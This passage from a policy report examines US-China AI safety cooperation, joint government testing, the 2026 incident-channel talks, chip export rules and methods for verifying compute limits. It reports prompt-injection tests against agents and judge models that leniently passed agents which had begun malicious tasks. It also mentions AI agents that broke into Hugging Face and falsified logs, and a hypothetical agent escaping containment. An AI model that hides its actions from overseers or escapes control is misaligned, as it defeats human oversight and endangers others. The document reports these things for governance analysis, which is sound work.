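Of the six subjects, rivals already share the most about alignment, because researchers publish so much of their work on it. American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries, on AI safety as well as other topics, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. Governments would have to decide whether to leave this exchange alone and whether to add unpublished methods from their companies. Both sides would gain if fewer systems anywhere escaped their developers' control. But alignment research is also more likely than the other five subjects to improve a rival's models, and Bucknall and colleagues do not assess it separately. Existing agreements are between friendly countries. For example, Canada signed a $1 million partnership with Britain's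 AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2025 to fund alignment research, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*.

### Comparing a test without exchanging the secrets

Suppose governments A and B each test whether their own companies' models can carry out cyberattacks, and each suspects the other's tests are poor. They want to compare methods without handing over any models or secret test items.

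Testers begin by defining what they are measuring, for example whether a model can find and exploit a flaw in an unfamiliar program without human help. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the first joint guidance from an international network of government testing bodies, recommends writing this definition before any test begins. It also recommends always scoring answers by the same criteria, but adapting the prompts to each model when the aim is to find out what it can do at its best, since a prompt that suits one model may hide another's ability.

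Next, A and B describe their secret tests to each other. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a web page by Canada's AI Safety Institute, advises evaluators to withhold the contents of sensitive datasets but explain how they built and checked the data, and to supply metadata and possibly synthetic examples. A might tell B that its test has 300 tasks, that professional hackers have solved all of them, and how long the hackers took. It might then show B five invented tasks of the same type.

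Each government then runs the same 100 public tasks on the same freely available model in its own laboratory. Suppose the model solves 30 tasks in A's laboratory and 50 in B's. The 95% confidence intervals, which show how much each score might vary by chance, run from about 22% to 40% and from 40% to 60%, so chance probably doesn't explain the difference. The governments compare their logs and find that some of A's tasks lacked a file the model needed. A learns, without revealing any secrets, that it has been underestimating models, perhaps in its secret tests too.

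Britain, the European Union and Australia have done something close to this. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how they ran two openly released models on two public sets of hacking tasks, Cybench (40 tasks) and Intercode (79). They first checked that their set-ups matched, then varied one setting at a time. In one task, four out of ten attempts failed because the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py". A keyword search of the Intercode results found signs of faults in the testing environment in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. Doubling the amount of text the models could process before an attempt was stopped produced almost no extra successes.

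In the last step, A and B privately apply the corrected method to their own models and secret tasks. Neither has to tell the other its score, which would show how much progress its developers had made. Because the testing is private, A cannot tell whether B really runs the tests or acts on the results.

Elicitation is the hardest thing to compare. NAAIMES warns that poor elicitation can make a model look less capable than it is, so a comparison that leaves it out misses a large source of error. But a rival could use the techniques if they were shared. The governments might settle for exchanging measures of effort, such as how many hours their testers spent and how many rounds of improvement they tried. These measures would show whether the testers had made too little effort, but not whether they lacked skill.

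A and B could share less about biological risk. A realistic test item may describe a step towards a weapon, and even the choice of topics could reveal what a state's defence laboratories know or fear. Uplift studies would address the danger most directly, since they measure whether people do better with a model's help than with other tools, such as an internet search. The network's guidance covers neither these studies nor red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break a model's safeguards), and it refers testers elsewhere for problems specific to AI agents.

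### Can safety be separated from capability?

All of this assumes that a government can share safety work without sharing capability. That is true for some subjects. Agreeing on the definition of an incident, for example, doesn't make a model more capable. The assumption is weakest for training methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind that people prefer. Bucknall and colleagues mention RLHF as a safety technique that also improves performance. A model that reliably does what its users ask is a better product and, for an army, a more useful weapon.

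Safety tests can also reveal how capable a model is. In the joint exercise, Canadian testers gave AI agents harmless tasks in English and Farsi, some with malicious instructions hidden in the material. The agents were harder to subvert in Farsi. The testers thought this was because the models were worse at following the hidden instructions in that language, and they expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as they improved. A government that shared such a result with a rival as evidence of safety would also be revealing a weakness in its models.

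A sceptic can conclude that a state should keep its best safety methods to itself, since a rival that received them could deploy reliable systems sooner. Against this, a rival's accident may cost more than a rival's improvement. In the earlier worked example, two states that race with a 3% risk of catastrophe can expect 1.85 each. Suppose one shares a method that cuts the risk to 2%, but the rival's improvement costs the sharer x out of the 5 that it receives if nothing goes wrong. Its expected payoff is then

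0.98 × (5 − x) − 100 × 0.02,

which exceeds 1.85 as long as x is below about 1.07. The sharer could lose a fifth of its prize and still come out ahead.

But the rival might use the method to speed up, as drivers sometimes do when given better brakes. If the risk then fell only to 2.8%, sharing would be worthwhile only if the sharer lost no more than about 0.2. So the decision depends on both the method and how the rival would use it. The nuclear locks were an easy case, because a lock doesn't make a warhead more powerful. The closest equivalents in AI may be systems that monitor and contain other AI systems. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could evaluate such systems together with less risk of improving each other's capabilities than if they evaluated the models directly. A new training method is much less like a lock, and a state would need to be quite worried about its rival's accidents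 before sharing one.

### The network of AI institutes

The most developed attempt to share testing methods is a network of government bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) and made Britain its coordinator, according to the British government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The Trump administration had already dropped "safety" from the name of the American institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for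 members*. The network's narrower purpose could help rivals cooperate, since states can agree on how to measure something without agreeing on what to do about it, but it may disappoint people who hoped the network would set safety rules.

Members held joint tests in November 2024 and February 2025 before the third and largest exercise, according to AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Seah and colleagues list nine participants in the third. The United States is not among them, although the Cybench hacking tasks ran on software that the American center had written. The institutes also tested whether two AI agents would commit fraud or leak private information, using tasks in nine languages. An agent could pass by refusing a harmful request or ignoring a malicious instruction hidden in a file. On average, one model passed about 46% of the tasks and the other about 23%. The best results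 in an earlier exercise, which used ordinary conversation, were about 99%, but the models and topics differed, so the comparison is rough.

The institutes also used two other models to judge the agents' behaviour. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with human assessors in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%, usually because the judges were too lenient. Some judges passed an agent that had started on a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. Testers everywhere use models to grade other models, so this finding would be as useful in Beijing as in London, and it would not help anyone build a stronger system.

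The network remained active in 2026, but its aims were modest. Members met in Seoul in the summer and completed their first joint guidance, and they plan to work next on testing agents, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance does not cover how to design new tests or interpret results, and governments are most likely to disagree about interpretation. NIST (2026), the American center's parent agency, said in February that the center intends to keep advocating for US interests in the network. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) advises even the British and American institutes, both members, to share some categories of information, withhold others and decide on the rest case by case.

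Sharing access to models has caused far more trouble than sharing methods. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that in September 2026 the White House asked the two companies not to give their newest models to AISI until the US government had tested them. An American official explained that the government wanted to secure its own systems first. Anthropic did not give AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Britain regained access in October, but that its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was cautious about how permanent any such arrangement could be. If the United States hesitates to let a close ally test an unreleased model, it is very unlikely to let China do so, but a comparison of methods like the one between A and B does not require that access.

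China is not a member of the network, and its government does not appear to have taken a public position on it. One likely obstacle is that Washington and Beijing disagree about the role of the United Nations in overseeing AI (Camp and Bachman, 2025, *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*). The network is outside the UN, and the United States and its partners chose its members. However, China was one of 30 countries, including the United States, that collaborated on an international report on the safety of advanced AI, whose interim version appeared in May 2024. Reviewing published research is much easier than testing models together, but Chinese testers could take that next step without joining the network. The two sets of hacking tasks and the software for running them are public, so a Chinese institute could repeat that part of the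 third exercise on a model that anyone can download, then publish its results for the others to compare.

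## The United States and China: talks on risk, controls on chips

The American and Chinese governments began official talks on AI in 2024, dropped them, and resumed them in 2026. During the same period, the United States tightened its controls on the chips that Chinese developers need, and China used its control of critical minerals to retaliate. The two governments have put some of their shared commitments on AI in writing, but the newest one, on military decisions, rests mainly on an American minister's statement in a television interview.

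### From Lima to Washington

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 that their governments would start a dialogue on AI. According to Fudan University in Shanghai, officials held the first round in Geneva in May 2024.

The two leaders went further that November at a summit in Lima, where they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* quotes these words from a White House statement and reports that an official Chinese summary made the same point. Even a brief joint position was unusual, because China had long resisted talks about its nuclear arsenal, which the US Defense Department expected to grow from 500 warheads to more than 1,000 by 2030. But the statement committed them to little, since they did not define human control or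 offer any way to check it. Biden left office two months later.

Official talks then lapsed. Before the September summit, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing wrote in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that it was remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone so long without talking officially while AI advanced quickly and incidents multiplied.

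President Donald Trump and Xi agreed to resume the talks in Beijing in May 2026. Afterwards US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping AI models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed on a dialogue between governments. But the state news agency Xinhua's report of his remarks, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), does not mention a protocol.

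The dialogue became more definite in late September, when Xi spent three days in Washington and, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), both governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents. The American text is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its passages on AI. The Chinese position comes from several statements. Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026) reports Beijing's summary of the leaders' talks. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي* carries a Chinese spokesperson's reply about the name, and Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports what Guo told journalists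 on 28 September.

| Subject | American text | Chinese statements |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | Intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Word for the technology | Both countries agreed to use "super intelligence" | China respects the wording that the United States uses |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To continue the dialogue and jointly prevent misuse and abuse |
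| Place in global governance | Not part of the quoted passages | A step towards AI that benefits all, with a central role for the United Nations |

The disagreement over the name is harmless because everyone knows which technology the two sides mean, but it shows how differently they can describe a single agreement. Similar looseness about the word "incident" would matter more. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would call for a warning or what a warning would contain.

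The last row reflects their lasting disagreement over global governance. Beijing wants a central role for the UN, which would give a voice to the many states that do not build frontier models, while Washington prefers to deal with China directly. Both can support a bilateral channel for now, but they would disagree about who should write any wider rules that grew out of it.

Their lists of dangers have more in common. Yeni Şafak reports that Bessent wanted future talks to cover autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. Xi's repeated call to keep AI under human control covers the agents, and his concern about misuse covers the spread of weapons capabilities.

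### The Shenzhen meeting

The White House had promised another exchange by November, when China would host the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Shenzhen. The week before, Bessent said the two sides would use the occasion to work out how to warn each other of safety problems and how to share methods for testing advanced systems. VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported on 16 November that the warning mechanism was not yet operational. Bessent had discussed it with Vice Premier He Lifeng in September, but the two governments still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

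Trump and Xi met three days later. Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times based on Xinhua's account. *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, in The Straits Times, reported that the Chinese summary also included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI. The White House had not published its own summary when these first reports appeared.

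The most specific commitment emerged the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The reports of the interview by Reuters (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, in The Straits Times) and Bloomberg (*Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, in Mint) both rely on his account.

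Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" on the same day, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026). Frudd's newspaper asked the White House about the agreement and received no answer before publication. Global Times' account of the meeting contains nothing about military decisions. Xi's phrase about human control is broad enough to include them, so Bessent may have described the conversation accurately. But the commitment has weaker support than the 2024 statement, which both governments issued in their own words.

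Its meaning is also uncertain, because Bessent's two phrases set different limits. If people must take part in *any* military decision that AI makes, neither army may use a drone that picks its own targets, but if the limit applies only to *major* actions, both may use such drones as long as a person approves the operation. The second reading fits American plans better. Frudd reports that Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, had announced in September an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

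CNBC asked Bessent how the United States could accept such limits and still win the AI race. He answered that the two matters were "very different" and that requiring a person's involvement in a major operation had nothing to do with competition. He is probably right about a decision to start a war, because such operations take days or weeks to prepare and a person's approval adds little delay. In missile defence or a fast cyberattack, a pause of seconds could decide the outcome, so a strict rule would put an army at a disadvantage. The narrower wording avoids these cases, where the promise would be hardest to keep.

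In Shenzhen, Trump told the other APEC leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety regulations and would work on them together, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Trump can consistently reject worldwide rules and accept an understanding with one rival, although the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presents the two presidents as opponents on the subject.

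The experts VOA interviewed before the November summit would have considered it a success if the two sides had begun to discuss recent incidents, safety practices and their views of the risks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University called this conversation "the low-hanging fruit". Neither government appears to have published the results of a separate working session, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials had that conversation. Reports of the leaders' meeting include no agreed definition of an incident and no starting date for the channel.

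### How a warning would travel

If an AI agent escaped from an American company's test environment and entered the computers of a hospital in China, a working channel would carry a warning from the company to the hospital in five steps.

First, the company has to notice, which is hard. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, falsified logs to hide what they had done.

The company must then tell its own government. It may keep quiet for fear of lawsuits, lost customers or prosecution, so the channel depends on the domestic reporting rules that Paul Triolo considers necessary. The American task force moved toward such rules in October, when it told developers to report security incidents. But if only one country required reporting, warnings from the other would still depend on its companies choosing to report.

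Next, officials judge the event against a threshold that the two governments have agreed on. They have not published one, and experts disagree about where it should lie. Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. If an agent entered a hospital's network, Washington would send a warning as soon as it knew under Triolo's threshold, but might wait until doctors could no longer work under Chan's. A low threshold would bring earlier and more frequent warnings, and each would reveal something about American systems to China. With a high threshold, officials would rarely speak and would have little practice when a serious case arose.

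In the fourth step, Washington notifies Beijing. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks with AI. She proposes that both leaders be warned quickly if an event affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. Lower-ranking officials could handle the hospital case.

China would still have to decide whether to believe the message. Its investigators may already have found the intrusion, and an accident can look exactly like espionage from inside the hospital's network. An American spy agency that had attacked the hospital would also call it an accident. The message would be more credible if it included details China can check, such as the internet addresses the agent used and the time the company shut it down. If the intruder keeps operating after that time, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

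Attribution is even harder when the model is free to download. If a criminal in a third country used a Chinese model to attack an American bank, Beijing might know nothing about it and deny responsibility. Bessent told CNBC that any AI-based attack "you see" comes from Chinese models, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A minister who assumes that attacks come from Chinese models will find it hard to believe China when it reports an accident.

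Finally, technical staff on both sides have to remove the agent and keep it from happening again. Triolo suggests they could work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. The hospital would benefit most from knowing which flaw the agent exploited and how it behaves once inside, but the company and American security agencies would least like to share those details. Triolo thinks a channel could stay useful when tensions are high, but that its survival would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

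The chain works only if all five steps do. If each step worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, the chain would work about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Making the fourth step perfect would raise that to only about 41%. Direct contact between Bessent and He can improve the fourth step, but it does not help if a company has not noticed its agent's escape or has chosen not to report it.

Some commentators have likened the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, prefer the precedent of the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the American and Chinese armed forces discuss safety at sea. They conclude that such talks can last when both sides meet regularly, keep the subject narrow and see some practical or strategic value in them. They also recommend setting up the channel before a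 crisis. Officials who had worked through a dozen minor cases would know whom to call and what a normal report looked like.

### The rule on rented chips

On 16 November, the day VOA reported that the warning mechanism was not yet working, the US Commerce Department announced new controls on advanced chips. They took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi.

American rules already restricted the sale of the most advanced chips to Chinese companies. But a Chinese developer could rent the same chips in another country's data centre and use them over the internet. The Commerce Department had advised that providing computing power as a service fell outside its export rules because the provider ships nothing to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

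The new rule regulates that service by controlling the supply of chips. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another listed country. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure of chip power in the export rules. That equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch.

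A data centre in Spain that plans to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company would exceed the limit, so an American supplier that knows of the plan must apply for a licence before shipping the chips. If the company wanted only 500, this part of the rule would not apply. The data centre can't avoid the limit by dividing 1,000 chips between two linked sites, because the rule counts them together. If it buys the chips for Spanish customers and later rents them to the Chinese company instead, it needs permission at that point. Operators that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule lets Chinese companies rent enough chips for smaller projects but not enough to train a frontier model, which takes many thousands.

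Suppliers also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that the chips will end up with Chinese users. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt, subject to reporting requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The rule may be vulnerable in court. WilmerHale notes that the Commerce Department had supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it believed that only Congress could extend them. Companies and others can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, and the department could still revise it.

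The department's announcement described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. So the Treasury helped to write the most important new restriction on China's AI industry while its secretary, Bessent, was negotiating the warning channel with He Lifeng. Bessent sees no contradiction. He argues that America's technological lead is its best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and that an agreement on human control is a separate matter.

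Chinese commentators broadly agree that more curbs will push Chinese firms to become self-sufficient, according to Asia Times (2026). Bessent gave some evidence for this when he told CNBC that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s, the best Nvidia chips they may buy under licence, because they were trying to develop their own. He also thought they were probably many years behind. If he is right on both points, the controls give the United States more time now but will reduce its leverage later, because an export ban does less harm to a country that makes its own chips.

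### Beijing's response

On 17 November, China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied with the rule and threatened countermeasures if Washington pressed ahead, CNA reports. It also accused the United States of violating understandings between the two leaders, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). The day before, the foreign ministry had criticised "closed, exclusive groupings" when a journalist asked about the San Francisco Declaration, a new agreement on AI supply chains between the United States and nine partners.

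Beijing has carried out such threats before. It banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, after Biden widened the chip controls. In September 2025, Washington extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China responded the next month with broad controls on rare earths. The two governments then paused both 2025 measures under a trade truce, and China suspended its mineral ban for a year.

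This time the ministry held back, and on 24 November, five days after the chip rule took effect, it extended the suspension of the mineral ban until 27 January 2027. But China still bans these exports to the American military, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). It can also restore the wider ban quickly, which is a serious threat because China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, a metal that chipmakers use.

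Zhou Mi, a researcher at an academy of the Chinese commerce ministry, described the extension as a sign of goodwill and flexibility. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund stressed in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that it lasts only two months and roughly matches the end of the tariff truce. These readings are compatible, because a government that wanted calm but also leverage would choose a short extension. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, quoted in The Straits Times, says Beijing blames the latest curbs on divisions within the Trump administration. Beijing therefore has reason to protect its relationship with Trump, whom she calls "Xi's best option".

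### Talks under pressure

The two presidents met despite the chip rule, and Xi called for cooperation on AI safety on the day it took effect. This suggests that rivals can discuss common dangers before they settle their competition. But Beijing had strong commercial reasons to keep the meeting friendly, and its restraint may have had little to do with AI safety. The commitments have also required very little of either side so far. Neither government has had to report an embarrassing accident or give up a weapon, and neither has agreed to slow its developers down.

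Each side also suspects the other's motives for talking. Trump told reporters in September that China wanted to halt American progress because the United States was so far ahead, according to Al Bayan. Asia Times reports that before the same summit, Chinese state media and commentators argued that Washington sought the talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. Both suspicions reflect the concern with relative gains that can prevent cooperation in a stag hunt. This concern is a smaller obstacle to a warning channel than to a limit on development, because a warning about a runaway agent does not slow down the country that receives it.

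Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He still sees some value in the talks, which could help both governments understand the risks and build confidence. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November either, but she believes even a modest agreement could become a foundation for more. McGuire's estimate would look less likely if China confirmed the agreement on military decisions, which would go somewhat beyond September's results, or if the two governments had a working channel with an agreed threshold.

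Other observers think conditions have become worse. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that AI safety talks had probably become less likely since the scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. The resulting fight within the American government has left Beijing unsure whom it can talk to. Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects more retaliation between the two countries once the new members take their seats in January. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit says a likely cause is a bill to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, which he regards as a red line for Beijing.

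Trade disputes have continued since Shenzhen. On 25 November, Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity. A Chinese commerce ministry spokesman asked the United States to return to dialogue and reserved the right to respond. Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami, which BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute* dates to 14 and 15 December. Reports on the meeting link it to tariffs and minerals and set out no agenda on AI. The two leaders could use it to confirm the military commitment in a joint text or to announce that the channel is open. The tariff truce will be a more urgent topic, because it expires on 10 January, less than four weeks after the summit.

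## How limits on AI development could be checked

Nothing Trump and Xi agreed to in 2026 limits how large a model either country may train. If their governments negotiated such a limit, each would want to know quickly if the other broke it, because a state has little reason to comply when its rival can cheat unnoticed.

Researchers who study this problem mostly propose monitoring chips. Anyone can copy software in seconds, whereas a frontier model requires thousands of specialised chips, which cost about $30,000 each in 2025, use a lot of electricity and come from a handful of factories.

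### What a government would have to prove

Suppose China promised to keep every training run below an agreed size. To convince the United States, China would have to show where its AI chips are, that they do only the work it has declared, and that it has no large undeclared site. Even a perfect record of the declared chips would provide little assurance if China had just as many at a secret site.

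Two surveys explain how a state might prove that it is keeping to limits on AI development. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine how the United States and China could check on each other. They wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts for *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed, and grouped the methods into six layers of checks. Both teams assume that a state that cheated would be wealthy and have skilled engineers and spies.

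### Locating the chips

The simplest method is a register in which each government lists its AI chips by place, type and serial number. Foreign inspectors visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. They also have to follow every new chip from the factory to its data centre, which is feasible because so few companies are involved. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print them, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory the chips need. China's own chipmakers would also have to admit inspectors.

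Servers in known places could also check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away, and several servers together can narrow down the area. The chip signs each reply with a private key, a secret number that no other device should have. If the owner extracted the key, another device could reply in the chip's place, so Scher and Thiergart think chips would need better protection against tampering. No foreigner would have to enter the building, and the checks would reveal only the chip's general location.

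Inspectors could instead search for secret data centres directly, but Scher and Thiergart expect this to be less reliable. Developers are learning to spread one training run across several sites, and a small site can look like any other building.

The United States has its own reasons to develop tools for tracking AI chips, such as enforcing its export controls. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine ways to check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what, and they think the same methods could help monitor an international agreement. Competition over chips may therefore produce some of the tools needed for cooperation. However, China would be slow to trust a tracking device that the United States had ordered for its export controls, and would probably insist on examining the design.

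### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can use a method called compute accounting in the surveys. The operator of a data centre logs every job. Inspectors pick some of the jobs at random and rerun them in a separate data centre that both sides trust not to leak the code or data. They also use power meters and other sensors to estimate how much work the chips did in total. They then subtract the confirmed jobs from that total and check whether the remainder is large enough to hide a forbidden run.

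Re-running a small sample of the entries in a log can be enough to expose cheating. If 1% of the entries are false, and a re-run always exposes a false entry, a verifier who re-runs 300 entries has a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, of catching at least one. Real re-runs would be less decisive, because the same job can give slightly different results each time and a cheat could design code or data to pass the test. A data centre that both Washington and Beijing trust would also be "a tall order", according to Scher and Thiergart.

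Inspectors could also attach monitoring devices to the chips. A network tap copies the data that chips send each other, so that a verifier can compare it with the log. Each government would suspect the other's devices, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record a cluster's traffic without relying on a processor that both sides trust. Verifiers would still have to work out which computations produced the traffic and whether the agreement allowed them.

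Limits on bandwidth between chips would make forbidden training impractical, so inspectors would have less need to recognise it. During training, chips constantly exchange large sets of corrections to the model, whereas a model that answers questions sends out little more than text. Inspectors could let groups of 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with anything outside. Each group could then serve customers but could not efficiently join the others in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart consider this especially promising because inspectors would need access to the hardware but not to any code.

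Security features inside the chips could give the most complete picture, for example by having each chip log its activities for confidential analysis. But they require the most trust in the manufacturer, and Baker and colleagues warn that data centres might have to replace chips that aren't secure enough.

### Evidence from people

Any employee of a secret AI project might report it. Whistleblower programmes require no new technology and can expose every kind of violation. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests copying the reward scheme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The paper also suggests offering asylum to informants and their families. An engineer in a military laboratory would run a much greater risk than a bank employee, so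 nobody knows how well the scheme would work for AI projects.

Inspectors could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies. Intelligence agencies could intercept messages, recruit agents and study satellite images without asking permission, but other countries would find it hard to confirm their conclusions.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: features inside the chips, network taps, external sensors combined with re-runs, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. Because the layers work differently, several mediocre ones could together make a good system. If each had only a 40% chance of exposing a violation, and they failed independently, at least one would expose it about 95% of the time (1 − 0.6⁶). That independence is doubtful for a hidden site, because taps and sensors on declared chips give no direct evidence about undeclared ones. Detecting a hidden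 site would depend mainly on supply records, informants and spies.

### Which methods are ready

Scher and Thiergart conclude that the vast majority of the approaches they examined need years of research and development. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) adopt a 2024 estimate of two to five years for monitoring built into chips. They did not shorten it because they knew of no significant progress in the year since.

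| Method | Readiness, as its proponents see it |
|---|---|
| Registers, inspections and cameras | Usable now, if governments grant access |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | In use in other fields; effectiveness for AI unclear |
| Checks on exported chips | About a year |
| Bandwidth limits | Minor changes to existing technology |
| Tamper-proof monitoring processor added to existing chips | Less than two years to design and test one version, then installation |
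| Secure monitoring built into chips | Two to five years of development, then perhaps four more to produce new chips |
| Re-running declared jobs | No date; needs trusted data centres and better tests |

Scher and Thiergart think governments could check many kinds of agreement very soon, because physical access can often replace missing technology. Governments that wanted an agreement next year would have to let foreign inspectors into their data centres, but they might be able to keep most inspectors out if they waited for better verification devices. Baker and colleagues don't say when those devices will be ready, and they expect states to be able to circumvent them until research has made substantial progress.

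Nobody has tried any of these methods against a determined state. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates registers, inspections and power monitoring highly for use in a treaty, largely because they resemble nuclear inspections. That resemblance makes them easier to negotiate, but chips are much easier to repurpose than reactors.

### How many chips a forbidden run needs

Take a chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100, and suppose that a training run uses 40% of that capacity. In 30 days, the chip performs

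10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 1.04 × 10²¹ FLOP.

A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the most that Scher and colleagues would allow, takes a month on about 960 chips, or about seven hours on 100,000. They give shorter times because they assume less precise arithmetic and chips running at 50% of capacity, so each chip does 2.5 times as much computation in the same time.

| H100-class chips | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP in this example | Time according to Scher and colleagues | How easily they think inspectors could find the site |
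|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 hours | Easily |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 28 hours | Probably fairly easily |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 289 days | 117 days | With difficulty below this size |
| 16 | 5 years | 2 years | With difficulty |

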